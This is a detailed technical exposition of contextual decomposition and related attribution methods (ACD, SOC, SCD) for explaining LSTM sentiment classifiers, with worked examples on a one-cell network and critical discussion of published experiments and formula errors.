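The one-cell network has no biases, so the bias share of its input gate is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Take "good" as the phrase. At the first step, "not" is context, so the −0.381 that it adds to the memory goes to $\gamma$. At the second step, this −0.381 pushes the gate down to 0.092, which leaves shares of 0 for the phrase and −0.408 for the context. The candidate, 0.905, belongs entirely to the phrase. Multiplying out gives two products:

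$$0.5 \times 0.905 = 0.453, \qquad -0.408 \times 0.905 = -0.369.$$

Contextual decomposition assigns the product of bias and phrase to $\beta$ and the product of context and phrase to $\gamma$. "Good" therefore scores +0.453, and $\gamma$ is $-0.381 - 0.369 = -0.750$.

If the phrase is "not", the same −0.381 goes into $\beta$ at the first step. At the second step the phrase moves the gate by −0.408, but the candidate now comes from outside the phrase, so both products go to $\gamma$, which ends at 0.084. If the phrase is "not good", there is no context, so everything goes to $\beta$.

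| Phrase | $\beta$ after "not" | $\gamma$ after "not" | $\beta$ after "good" | $\gamma$ after "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.381 | 0 | −0.381 | +0.084 | −0.297 |
| "good" | 0 | −0.381 | +0.453 | −0.750 | −0.297 |
| "not good" | −0.381 | 0 | −0.297 | 0 | −0.297 |

The interaction is therefore

$$-0.297 - (-0.381 + 0.453) = -0.369.$$

This is exactly the effect of the closed gate, $(0.092 - 0.5) \times 0.905$, and it equals the interaction measured earlier by running the network with only some of the words present. These values agree because the example is so small. In each gate, either the phrase or the context is absent, so averaging over orderings has no effect. In a full-sized LSTM, both are usually present, and $\beta$ then depends partly on the surrounding words.

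CD can distinguish cases that the cell decomposition cannot. For the network with its gate fixed at 0.5 and a faintly positive second word, CD gives word scores of −0.381 and +0.084 and an interaction of zero. If the network instead stores "not" in a memory cell with no weight in the final layer and uses it only to close the gate, "not" scores 0 and "good" scores +0.453. The phrase scores +0.084, so the interaction is still −0.369.

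CD's word scores need not add up to the network's output. The scores for "not" and "good" sum to +0.072, although the output is negative, so colouring the two words by their CD scores alone would give a reader the wrong impression of this prediction. The additive property holds only between $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for one chosen phrase.

Some of the printed formulas for CD contain errors that affect anyone implementing it. In the appendix of Murdoch and colleagues' paper, the general recursion has the wrong condition on one term, the current word's share of the forget gate multiplied by $\beta_{t-1}^c$. This term should go to $\gamma$ when the word is outside the phrase, but the printed condition is $t > q,\ t < r$, which describes the words between the phrase's first and last. As printed, the formula counts the term twice for those words and drops it after the phrase ends. The derivation in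 the main text and the code both handle this term correctly. The appendix of Murdoch's thesis repeats the error and also omits the product of the phrase's earlier effect on the input gate and the new word's candidate. In the one-cell network that product is −0.369, so without it "not good" would score +0.072 and CD would find no negation.

### An exact sum with a conventional split

$\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to the true state at every step. The shares of each gate add up to the gate's value, and each product goes to exactly one of the two parts, so if the sum is correct at one step, it is also correct at the next. According to a note in the code, the two final scores should add up to the LSTM's output without the last layer's bias, which gives a way to check this.

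But all $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ ways to distribute the 15 products between the two parts give an exact sum. Exactness is therefore a good test for programming errors, but it isn't evidence that the split is right. The split depends on a few conventions, some of which make a large difference.

CD's most important choice is to assign products of phrase and context to $\gamma$. The one-cell network has only one such product, −0.369, and CD differs from several older methods only in where it puts this product. CD leaves it out of both word scores. Adding it to both gives the occlusion scores, adding half of it to each gives the Shapley values, and adding all of it to "good" gives the cell decomposition's scores. CD's choice is reasonable for studying interactions, because it keeps them out of the scores of the parts.

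The convention overstates a phrase's contribution when later words make the network forget it. Suppose again that a full stop follows "not good" and lowers the forget gate to 0.2, when it would otherwise be 1. The gate's bias share is 1 and the full stop's share is −0.8. For the phrase "not good", $\beta$ stays at −0.297, while the product of the full stop's share and the phrase's content, $-0.8 \times (-0.297) = +0.238$, goes to $\gamma$. The phrase score is therefore −0.297, although the network's final score is only −0.059. The phrase score is what "not good" would have contributed if the context had not changed the gate, and a large part of that never reached the output.

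Conversely, if a later word opens a gate and lets the phrase's content through, the additional content goes to $\gamma$ and the phrase gets no credit for it. Jumelet and colleagues object to this for verb agreement, where the subject alone determines whether the verb should be singular or plural, but the words between subject and verb determine when the network needs that information. Jumelet and colleagues therefore move some of the mixed products to $\beta$.

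Whether the bias should come first in the orderings is harder to judge. If a gate has a bias of 2 and the context adds −4, the gate's value is $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$. With the bias first, the bias's share is 0.881 and the context's share is −0.762. With all orderings allowed, and the constant 0.5 still counted with the bias, the shares are 0.741 and −0.622. Jumelet and colleagues prefer to allow all orderings because, they argue, fixing the bias first inflates its contribution by making it independent of the size of the other terms.

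That independence is also an advantage. The phrase's new content enters $\beta$ multiplied by the bias's share of the input gate. Fixing that share at $\sigma(b_i)$ keeps it the same in every sentence. With all orderings allowed, it would be 0.881 without any context and 0.741 in the context above, so the phrase score would depend more on the surrounding words. Murdoch and colleagues give no figures for the improvement they saw. Jumelet and colleagues noticed the effect of the convention only after the review of their paper. Switching to all orderings changed their numbers but not their conclusions.

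In the one-cell network, the order makes no difference because the bias is zero, but the placement of the constant 0.5 matters a lot. If it counted as part of the context, a word's contribution through a resting gate would not reach $\beta$. "Not", "good" and "not good" would all score 0, and $\gamma$ would contain the whole −0.297, although the sum of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ would still be exact.

At each step, the network adds the product of two biases, $B_i \odot B_g$, to its memory regardless of the words. The paper always assigns this product to $\gamma$, but the code assigns it to $\beta$ when the current word is inside the phrase, a rule that Jumelet and colleagues also use and describe as a later addition to the method. If the candidate in the one-cell network has a bias of 0.1, for example, the network's score for "not good" becomes −0.262. The paper's rule splits this into −0.407 for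 the phrase and +0.145 for $\gamma$, even though no word is outside the phrase. The biases account for about 0.100 of the amount in $\gamma$. The other 0.046 arises because the bias content in $\gamma$ affects the gate at the second step, and CD treats its effect on "good" as an effect of context.

Under the code's rule, the whole sentence scores −0.262, which is the network's actual output. According to Murdoch's thesis, CD scores converge to the final prediction once the phrase includes all of the input. For an LSTM with biases, this is true of the code's rule but not of the paper's. The paper's rule has the advantage of giving a word with an all-zero embedding a score of exactly zero, whereas the code's rule generally gives such a word some credit for the biases at its step.

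CD splits the other gates into shares but multiplies both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by the whole output gate $o_t$. Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting the output gate as well did not improve the results, and the code contains the split version only as inactive lines. Because the gate's value depends on every word so far, some influence of the context gets into $\beta$. A final word that halves the output gate in every cell also halves the score of every phrase before it, while a final word that halves the forget gate can leave those phrases' stored content in $\beta$ unchanged. There is no principled reason for this difference between the gates, and Jumelet and colleagues split both.

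### One forward pass per phrase

According to Murdoch's thesis, one run of CD takes about as much computation as one forward pass through the network. It does somewhat more arithmetic, because the recurrent matrices $V_k$ multiply $\beta_{t-1}$ and $\gamma_{t-1}$ separately and each activation function needs several evaluations. It requires no training, backward pass or sampling. But each run scores only one phrase, so the total computation depends on how many phrases the user wants to examine.

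Scoring all $T$ single words takes $T$ runs, about the same as occlusion. Scoring an interaction between two words takes three runs, one for each word and one for the pair. A sentence of $T$ words has $T(T+1)/2$ phrases of consecutive words, which is 210 for a 20-word sentence and 1,378 for the longest SST reviews, which have 52 words. Since each run also takes $T$ steps, the computation needed to score every phrase grows with the cube of the sentence length. Scoring only the phrases in a sentence's parse tree takes far fewer runs. A binary parse tree has $2T - 1$ phrases, counting single words, or 103 for a 52-word review.

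The steps before a phrase begins are the same as in an ordinary forward pass, so a program could compute them once and reuse them for every phrase that starts later. The code in the INK Lab @ USC repository instead starts again from the first word for each phrase.

The code also accepts a phrase made of several separate stretches of text. This works because the recursion only checks whether the current word is in the phrase. A user can score "not" and "good" together in "not a very good film" while treating the other words as context. But allowing gaps raises the number of possible phrases in a $T$-word text to $2^T - 1$, and scoring them all is as impractical as calculating exact Shapley values.

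For long texts, scoring even the consecutive phrases takes a lot of computation. A Yelp review of average length, 160 words, has 12,880 of them. For computational reasons, Murdoch and colleagues limited their analysis of CD on Yelp to a random selection of reviews with at most 40 words.

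## Extracting negation and phrase hierarchies from sentiment models

The one-cell network is designed to negate "good", but a full-sized LSTM learns its weights in training and could classify "not good" correctly without learning negation in general. Murdoch and colleagues used CD to look for negation, and for similar effects between longer phrases, in two trained sentiment models. Their SST model classifies 87.2% of reviews correctly, compared with 83.2% for a logistic regression that ignores word order. On Yelp, the LSTM's error rate is 4.6%, compared with 5.7% for a logistic regression on short word sequences. The simpler models evidently classify most reviews correctly, so the experiments concentrate on phrases where context should matter.

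### Phrases that oppose their surroundings

One Yelp review contains the negative phrase "used to be my favorite", although "favorite" itself is strongly positive, with a logistic regression coefficient in the 93rd percentile. Murdoch and colleagues compared CD with gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and the cell decomposition. All four older methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. CD gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. The same pattern appeared with "not worth the time".

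To find out whether this was typical, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp reviews for strongly positive or negative phrases of at most five words that contain a strong subphrase of the opposite sentiment. A phrase or subphrase counted as strong if its absolute score in the logistic regression was above 1.5. A method that recognizes the subphrases should score the positive ones higher than the negative ones. The two distributions of scores are nearly identical with the older methods but clearly separated with CD. They show this only in plots and give no measure of the separation.

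The comparison on longer passages in SST uses reviews in which a phrase labelled with the opposite sentiment takes up between one and two thirds of the text. One such review begins "It's easy to love Robin Tunney" and ends by complaining that "it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". Occlusion can remove the whole phrase at once. For gradient × input, integrated gradients and the cell decomposition, the phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores.

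The measure is a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, $D$. It is the largest value, over all thresholds, of the share of negative phrases that score below the threshold minus the share of positive phrases that do. A value of 1 means complete separation, and 0 means that no threshold separates the phrases in the right direction. If there were equally many positive and negative phrases, the best threshold would sort a fraction $(1+D)/2$ of them correctly. The last column below gives this fraction.

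| Method | Separation | Correctly sorted at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 | 87.0% |
| Gradient × input | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| Occlusion | 0.58 | 79.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 66.5% |
| Cell decomposition | 0 | 50.0% |

CD leads gradient × input, but not by an enormous margin. The result for integrated gradients is odder than it looks in the table, because the method gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score. Its separation at a threshold of zero can therefore be at most 0.13, so the 0.33 must come from a threshold below zero. The scores contain some information about these phrases, but their signs are close to useless.

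The cell decomposition scores negative phrases higher than positive ones. Murdoch and colleagues argue that the older methods mix information about the whole document into the score of each part, which would explain the reversed scores. Every positive phrase in this test comes from a negative review and every negative phrase from a positive review, so a method whose scores mostly follow the review's overall sentiment will rank them in the wrong order.

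### What the phrase labels measure

Arras and colleagues argue that comparing attributions with human phrase labels or a linear classifier's scores may be misleading, because both the labels and the scores ignore the rest of the sentence.

They are right about the labels. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) describes how the labels were collected. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated phrases on a slider with 25 positions, and three people rated each phrase. The phrases were drawn at random from the whole collection so that what follows a phrase would not influence its label. Someone who labelled "my favorite" as positive did not know that "used to be" came before it.

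A label for the phrase alone is a sensible standard for CD, whose $\beta$ is supposed to contain only what comes from the phrase. It suits occlusion less well, because occlusion measures what happens when the phrase is removed from a particular sentence. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, illustrate the difference with "not interesting". Occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score because the text becomes less negative without it. That correctly describes the network's behaviour, but the test counts it as a mistake. The experiments are therefore good evidence that CD works roughly as intended, but much weaker evidence that the other methods misdescribe the network.

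A simpler alternative to CD for scoring a phrase by itself is to run the network on the phrase alone. In the one-cell network, this gives "good" a score of +0.453, the same as CD. Murdoch and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison, but Jin and colleagues did. They trained an LSTM on SST without the phrase labels and correlated each method's scores with the labels of all phrases in the parse trees. The correlation was 0.56 for running the phrase alone, 0.49 for occlusion and 0.47 for CD.

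This is consistent with the separation of 0.74, because most phrases in a parse tree don't oppose the review around them, and occlusion should do worst on the ones that do. But it means CD's advantage in matching human labels is limited to selected cases. When agreement with the labels is the only criterion, the low-compute baseline is hard to beat.

### Negation as an interaction

The negation experiment uses CD to extract negations, which a list of word scores cannot provide. In SST's parse trees, each phrase divides into two parts. Murdoch and colleagues searched the training set for phrases of fewer than ten words whose first part has a negation word among its first two words and whose second part is positive or negative. They used eleven negation words, including "not", "n't", "never", "lacks" and "remotely". Because the labels are noisy, they also accepted cases in which the whole phrase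 is non-neutral and the second part contains a non-neutral phrase. They classified each negation as positive or negative by the label of the whole phrase, so "isn't a bad film" is a positive negation and "isn't very interesting" is a negative one.

The interaction for each phrase is the CD score of the whole phrase minus the CD scores of the negation term and the negated phrase. Interactions for positive and negative negations separate clearly, and both lie toward the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions. Comparing them with this distribution is a useful control, because a non-zero interaction alone would not be evidence of negation. Any two words that push the same memory cell toward its limit will interact a little, since tanh flattens out. The control is not quite fair, though, because the reference distribution comes from phrases of fewer than five words, while the negations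 can have up to nine, and longer phrases may have larger interactions anyway.

The sign of an interaction is also easy to misread. Give the one-cell network a word "bad" with a weight of −1.5, the mirror image of "good". Alone it scores −0.453. After "not" the gate is nearly shut, so "bad" adds only −0.084, and "not bad" scores −0.464. The interaction is

$$-0.464 - (-0.381 - 0.453) = +0.369.$$

The interaction in "not bad" is as strongly positive as the one in "not good" is negative, yet the network scores "not bad" as slightly worse than "bad". A positive interaction shows that "not" weakened "bad", but the phrase score is also needed to tell whether the network treats the phrase as positive.

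Among the older methods, only occlusion can produce interaction scores that aren't zero by construction. Its scores for positive and negative negations overlap noticeably around zero, which Murdoch and colleagues interpret as a high rate of missed negations. The same subtraction reverses the interaction's sign for occlusion, because occlusion's word scores together count the interaction twice. For "not good", it gives $-0.297 - (-0.750 + 0.084) = +0.369$. Flipping the sign back would not reduce the overlap.

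The vector $\beta_T$ can also represent a phrase. Murdoch and colleagues averaged it over all occurrences of each word and each two-part interaction in the training and validation data, then found the nearest neighbours by the angle between vectors. The neighbours of "not entertaining" include "not funny" and "not engaging", and those of "not bad" include "never dull", "n't drag" and "never fails". Without the negation, "drag" is close to "bad".

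A network trained to separate two classes will tend to group phrases by sentiment whatever the method, so finding "awful" near "bad" is not very surprising. The neighbours listed for "not bad" are more interesting because they all use words like "never" and "without", even though plain positive words were also available. This suggests that the vectors retain something about how a phrase came to be positive. But the five examples are hand-picked, and Murdoch and colleagues themselves call the evidence anecdotal.

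### Building a tree from phrase scores

In all these experiments, researchers chose the phrases using a search rule or with the help of SST's parse trees. A user with a new sentence has no such guidance. In *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) proposed agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which uses CD scores to select a small set of nested phrases.

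1. Compute the CD score of every word, and put the words in a queue ranked by score.
2. Take out the group with the highest rank, together with every group that comes close enough to it, and add them to the tree. The threshold $k$ for "close enough" is 90% for text and 95% for images.
3. Extend each group just added by one neighbouring word. Put the extended group in the queue, ranked by the difference between its CD score and that of the original group.
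4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one group covers the whole sentence.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the result with "not very good". In their tree, "very" and "good" first combine into a very positive phrase, and adding "not" then makes the full phrase negative.

The one-cell network reproduces this tree if "very" has a weight of 0.5. The word then adds a small positive amount to the memory, which opens the gate wider for the words that follow. With all three words, the score is −0.233. The table shows each round of the loop, which ranks groups by absolute value and selects every group with at least 90% of the largest value.

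| Round | Group added | CD score | Value used for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "good" | +0.453 | 0.453 |
| 2 | "very good" | +0.858 | 0.405 |
| 2 | "not" | −0.381 | 0.381 |
| 3 | "not very good" | −0.233 | 1.091 |

The word "not" narrowly misses the threshold in the first round (0.381 against 0.407) and passes it in the second, when the top rank has fallen to 0.405.

Two details of the algorithm need interpretation. The first is how it ranks phrases. Ranking by the plain score would favour positive phrases, so some use of absolute values seems necessary. *Inducing Grammar from Long Short-Term Memory Networks by Shapley Decomposition* (Zhang and Nie, 2020) describes a simplified version that ranks words by absolute value. The second is the score used to rank extended groups. Singh and colleagues call it an interaction score, but their pseudocode subtracts only the score of the group being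 extended, so the new word's own score remains in the difference. Of the 0.405 for "very good", 0.231 is the score of "very", and only 0.174 is an interaction in the sense used so far. A strong word can therefore join a group early without interacting with it. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) later defined the interaction between two groups as the combined score minus the scores of the original groups, which would avoid this problem if the scores of both groups are subtracted.

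Singh and colleagues used the trees to examine mistakes. Their SST model, with 86.2% accuracy, wrongly classified one negative review as positive. The tree marks "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The score becomes positive for the whole review only when these two phrases combine. Singh and colleagues conclude that the LSTM has learned a mistaken positive interaction between them. The colours in the tree don't establish this, though it may be right, because the total would also be positive if the praise simply outweighed the criticism, with no interaction. Telling the difference would require subtracting the two phrase scores from the total.

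They also collected the highest-scoring phrases of each length from the trees for SST's validation set. The three-word list includes "bleak and desperate" and "conspicuously lacks.", where the full stop counts as a word. All the phrases have the sentiment that ACD assigns to them.

Such a tree shows how CD's phrase scores nest, not the order in which the network computes. An LSTM processes words from left to right and never forms a separate state for "very good" in "not very good". In the one-cell network, "very" adds 0.043 to the memory and "good" adds 0.105, and the memory never holds a value close to +0.858.

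Zhang and Nie tested whether ACD trees reflect grammatical structure. They built trees for SST sentences of fewer than 20 words, because the running time grows with the cube of the sentence length and made longer sentences impractical. They then compared the phrases in these trees with those from a standard parser. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 30.2 for an LSTM with 500 memory cells and 29.7 for one with 50, compared with 27.6 for random trees. They also trained new networks to combine words in the order given by the trees. The better type of network classified 78.1% of sentences correctly with the parser's trees, but 58.0% and 63.3% with the two sets of ACD trees.

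The trees overlap poorly with grammar, so they are not evidence that the LSTM has learned syntax. They can still be good explanations because, as Zhang and Nie note, the groups of words that matter for sentiment need not be grammatical units.

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) builds a tree from the top down. Its method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the interaction between neighbouring parts is weakest. HEDGE needs only the model's outputs on partly masked texts, so it works for any classifier. It measures an interaction as the joint effect of two neighbouring spans minus their separate effects, averaged over versions of the text with nearby spans present or masked. In "a waste of good performance", HEDGE identifies "waste of good" as the most important phrase, in which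 the neighbouring words outweigh "good".

Chen and colleagues also tried merging from the bottom up with the same interaction measure, and it worked worse. This is some evidence against ACD's bottom-up approach, but not against its scores, because they didn't run the comparison with CD. One plausible reason is that merging commits to its first groupings based on single words, when it has the least context.

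### Rules for linear, ReLU and pooling layers

The clustering loop needs only a score for each group from the model, so Singh and colleagues could apply it to images once they had CD scores for convolutional networks. These networks have no gates and consist mostly of weighted sums, rectified linear units (ReLU) that replace negative numbers with zero, and pooling layers that keep the largest value in each small region. Each layer takes the parts $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the layer below and must produce two parts that add up to its true output.

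For a linear or convolutional layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, the weights apply to each part separately, and the bias is shared in proportion to the size of the results:

$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b, \qquad \gamma' = W\gamma + \frac{|W\gamma|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b.$$

For a ReLU, the chosen group gets what it would produce alone, and the rest of the input gets the remainder:

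$$\beta' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta).$$

A max-pooling layer selects positions using the full values $\beta + \gamma$, as in an ordinary forward pass, and then copies both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from those positions. Dropout, which zeroes or rescales values, applies to both parts in the same way.

Singh and colleagues' first method extended the LSTM rules directly and was similar to one that Fréderic Godin and colleagues developed at the same time, but it performed badly on deep image networks. Sharing out the bias made the heat maps less noisy. The new ReLU rule stopped scores from becoming unrealistically large in areas that should not affect the decision. Neither change made much difference on the smaller models for SST and handwritten digits.

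Unlike CD's usual rules, the ReLU rule does not average over orderings. Suppose the group contributes 2 to a unit and the rest contributes −3, so the unit's output is 0. Averaging assigns 1 to the group, while the ReLU rule assigns 2 to the group and −2 to the rest. If the group instead contributes −2 and the rest contributes 3, the output is 1. Averaging assigns −1 to the group because it lowers the output, while the ReLU rule assigns it 0. The ReLU rule is simpler and makes the group's score at this step independent of the context, but it ignores any suppression that the group exerts on a unit.

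When Jin and colleagues correlated scores with SST's phrase labels, ACD reached only 0.19 on the LSTM, compared with 0.47 for CD. The low figure may reflect a rule that was never meant for LSTM gates. Singh, Ha and Yu refer readers back to the original CD rules for sigmoid and tanh, but Jin and colleagues describe ACD as replacing the rule for activation functions in general, so that the phrase gets the function of $\beta$ alone. In an LSTM gate, that would give a phrase a share of 0.5 even where it contributes nothing.

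### A study with eleven graduate students

Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students at their university, all of whom had taken a machine learning class, to compare ACD with CD, integrated gradients and occlusion. The study covered SST, MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (labelled photographs).

In one task, the students had to pick the more accurate of two models by looking at explanations of their predictions. The worse model was a copy of the better one with 25% of its weights shuffled for SST and MNIST, and 0.8% for ImageNet. Each question showed one example that only the first model got right and one that only the second got right, so students couldn't just choose the model that was correct. Each student answered three questions for each method and dataset, for a total of 36 comparisons.

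In the other task, the students saw four explanations of the same correct prediction and ranked them by how much each made them trust the model. In the reported averages, 4 is the best possible rank.

| Data | Accuracy of the two models | Picking the better model | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 85.8% and 79.8% | ACD significantly ahead of integrated gradients and occlusion, but not of CD | ACD significantly ahead of all three |
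| MNIST | 97.7% and 79.6% | All methods similar | ACD significantly ahead of occlusion only |
| ImageNet | 42.8% and 32.3% | Only ACD better than chance, but no significant lead (p between 0.07 and 0.15) | ACD significantly ahead of all three, average rank 3.5 |

On SST, only ACD and CD beat guessing. The gap between them wasn't significant, so the study doesn't show that the tree helped anyone choose a text model, and the benefit may have come entirely from the CD scores. The study was also too small to settle whether the tree helped. Eleven students answered three questions each for every method and dataset. With 33 answers, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, even if the answers are independent. They probably aren't, because every student saw the same three sets of examples.

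The trust results are statistically stronger, with p below 0.005 for SST and ImageNet, but less useful. The students ranked explanations only for predictions that the better model got right, so explanations that made every model look sensible would have done well, even for models that deserve no trust. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the trust results are evidence of plausibility. Picking the better model is closer to a practical test, because an explanation that makes both models look sensible doesn't help students choose between them.

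### Hierarchies under adversarial changes

An adversarial change is a small alteration to an image, chosen to make a network misclassify it. Singh and colleagues used MNIST to test whether ACD's hierarchies stay similar after such changes. They ranked the pixels of each original and altered image by when each pixel joined the hierarchy, then correlated the two rankings. Because a hierarchy depends on the class being explained, they averaged the results for the original and altered predictions. For comparison, they ran the same clustering with occlusion scores instead of CD scores. Each reported correlation is an average over 100 randomly chosen predictions.

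| Attack | ACD | Clustering with occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| DeepFool | 0.694 | 0.202 |
| Boundary | 0.684 | 0.155 |
| Gradient | 0.662 | 0.196 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.590 | 0.131 |

ACD's hierarchies are much more stable under every attack. In one example, the network classifies an altered 0 as a 6, but the hierarchy is nearly the same as the original image's. Singh and colleagues conclude that ACD captures fundamental features of an image and is largely immune to the noise that adversarial attacks exploit.

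It is not obvious that an explanation should be immune to this noise. The altered pixels changed the network's decision, so a faithful explanation of the new decision has to differ somewhere from the original explanation. The difference may well be in the scores, which the correlation ignores because it uses only the order of the pixels. But the rankings would also be stable if ACD mainly followed the shape of the digit and depended little on the network. Running ACD on a network with randomized weights would help separate the two possibilities. If the hierarchies stayed the same with random weights, their stability would come from the images.

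## Why phrase scores depend on context, and how sampling addresses it

In the tree for "not very good", CD gave the phrase "very good" a score of +0.858. If the one-cell network processes "very good" without "not", its output is +0.955. Subtracting the scores of the two words (0.231 and 0.453) leaves an interaction of 0.174 with "not" and 0.272 without it. The interaction should describe how "very" and "good" combine, but it also depends on "not", which is outside the phrase.

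Jin and colleagues' main objection to CD is that its phrase scores can depend on context. Subtracting the scores of two parts from the score of their combination isolates the interaction only if each part's score is independent of the other part. If the score of "good" already includes some effect of "very", subtracting it also removes part of the interaction. Jin and colleagues therefore require a phrase's score to stay the same when the other words in the sentence change, a property they call context independence. CD's formulas for $\beta$ don't guarantee this.

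### Where the context gets in

The context enters at CD's activation step, which averages over whether the phrase or its context comes first. Suppose the phrase contributes $\beta = 1.5$ to the sum inside a tanh and there is no bias. The phrase's share of the output then depends on the context's contribution $\gamma$:

| $\gamma$ | Phrase first | Context first | CD's share for the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
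| −1 | 0.905 | 1.224 | 1.064 |
| 0 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| +1 | 0.905 | 0.225 | 0.565 |

The phrase's share of 1.064 is larger than any output of tanh, which is always below 1. This is possible because a share measures how much the phrase changes the output, and two outputs of tanh can differ by almost 2. When the context is added first, for example, the phrase moves the output from −0.762 to +0.462. The share therefore can't be what the phrase produces by itself.

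The agglomerative version, ACD, removes $\gamma$ from the activation step and would give the phrase 0.905 in all three rows. But phrase scores still depend on context in its linear layers, where Singh and colleagues divide the bias in proportion to the sizes of the two contributions. If a phrase contributes 1 to a unit with a bias of 0.5, it gets 1.5 when the context contributes nothing, but only 1.125 when the context contributes 3 or −3.

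Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, give an example in which the two groups of inputs don't interact at all:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3 + 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + 1.$$

Suppose the first ReLU outputs 3. The proportional rule gives $x_1$ and $x_3$ together a score of 3.75 if the second ReLU outputs 1, and 3.5 if it outputs 3, because $x_2$ changes their share of the final constant.

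These arguments show that a phrase's score depends on its context, but not by how much in a trained LSTM. In the one-cell network, context lowers the score of "very good" by about a tenth, while "good" scores 0.453 whatever word comes before it. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds its own interaction measure on CD, likewise treats the way credit is divided between a phrase and its interactions as a source of approximation error.

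### Sampling the neighbouring words

Running the network on the phrase alone would remove the context completely. But a network trained on whole sentences may behave strangely on fragments. Jin and colleagues instead keep a full sentence around the phrase and average over many possible contexts. For a phrase $p$, they define

$$\phi_n(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat{x}) - S(\hat{x} \setminus p)\big],$$

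where $\hat{x}$ is the sentence with new words in the $n$ positions nearest the phrase on each side, and $\hat{x} \setminus p$ is the same sentence with the phrase masked. As $n$ grows to the length of the sentence, this becomes an average over all sentences that contain the phrase, and that average is their definition of context-independent importance.

Most longer phrases occur too rarely in the training data to provide enough contexts. Jin and colleagues therefore trained an LSTM language model in both directions on the same data to generate replacement context words that fit the phrase and the rest of the sentence.

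Their simpler algorithm, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), applies the definition directly:

1. Mask the neighbouring words and sample replacements from the language model.
2. Run the classifier on the new sentence.
3. Replace the phrase with padding, keep the sampled neighbours, and run the classifier again.
4. Repeat this for $K$ samples and average the differences in the score.

In the main experiments, $K$ is 20 and $n$ is 10.

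On the one-cell network, suppose the sampler puts "not", "very" or a word with zero weight before "good", equally often. "Good" adds 0.084, 0.724 or 0.453 to the score, so its SOC score is 0.420. For "not", let the sampled next word be "good", "bad" or a word with zero weight. The three differences are −0.750, −0.012 and −0.381, and their average is −0.381. The whole phrase has no context left to sample and scores −0.297. The interaction is therefore

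$$-0.297 - (-0.381 + 0.420) = -0.336.$$

Plain occlusion gave +0.369 here, with the wrong sign. SOC restores the sign and comes close to the −0.369 measured from the network's outputs.

Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD) uses the samples inside the network:

1. Sample $K$ contexts for the phrase, as in SOC.
2. Run the network on each sampled sentence and record the input $h$ to every activation function.
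3. Carry $\beta$ forward as in CD, but at each activation function $\sigma$ replace CD's split with the average over the recorded inputs,

$$\beta' = \frac{1}{K}\sum_h \big[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h - \beta)\big].$$

With $\beta = 1.5$ and sampled $\gamma$ values of −1, 0 and 1, the phrase's share of the tanh is 0.785 regardless of the sentence being explained.

SCD also changes how CD handles the gates. It treats a product like any other nonlinear function and gives the phrase the average difference between the product with and without its contribution:

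$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}\big[(\beta_1+\gamma_1) \odot (\beta_2+\gamma_2) - \gamma_1 \odot \gamma_2\big].$$

CD puts the mixed products of phrase and context in $\gamma$, while SCD averages them over contexts and puts them in $\beta$. This makes SCD closer to averaged occlusion than its name suggests. On the one-cell network, with the samples above, SCD and SOC give the same scores for "not", "good" and "not good".

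### Results on three datasets

Jin and colleagues tested both algorithms on SST, Yelp and TACRED. TACRED is a relation extraction dataset, where a network has to name the relation between two entities in a sentence. The word columns give the correlation between word scores and the coefficients of a linear model that ignores word order. The phrase column gives the correlation with SST's phrase labels. GradSHAP combines integrated gradients with ideas from Shapley values. "Corpus average" estimates the expectation from training sentences without a language model. All figures are for LSTMs.

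| Method | SST words | SST phrases | Yelp words | TACRED words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.768 | 0.735 |
| SCD | 0.715 | 0.566 | 0.779 | 0.682 |
| Corpus average | 0.727 | 0.496 | 0.909 | 0.766 |
| Phrase alone | 0.680 | 0.559 | 0.791 | 0.577 |
| GradSHAP | 0.702 | 0.540 | 0.739 | 0.665 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 0.490 | 0.694 | 0.576 |
| CD | 0.623 | 0.473 | 0.745 | 0.651 |
| ACD | 0.250 | 0.186 | 0.502 | 0.029 |

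Both sampling methods outperform CD in every column. On SST phrases, they do barely better than running the model on the phrase alone, and on Yelp they do worse. The corpus average has the best word scores throughout, but it does poorly on phrases because long ones rarely recur, which pushes its scores towards those of plain occlusion.

The word correlations should favour any method that averages over contexts, because they compare its scores with a linear model that has one coefficient per word for all contexts. Jin and colleagues also averaged every method's scores over repeated occurrences in the SST test set. CD's word correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.70 and SOC's from 0.72 to 0.74, which narrowed the gap from 0.10 to 0.04. The gap on phrases hardly changed (0.48 for CD and 0.57 for SOC), so the phrase results are better evidence for sampling.

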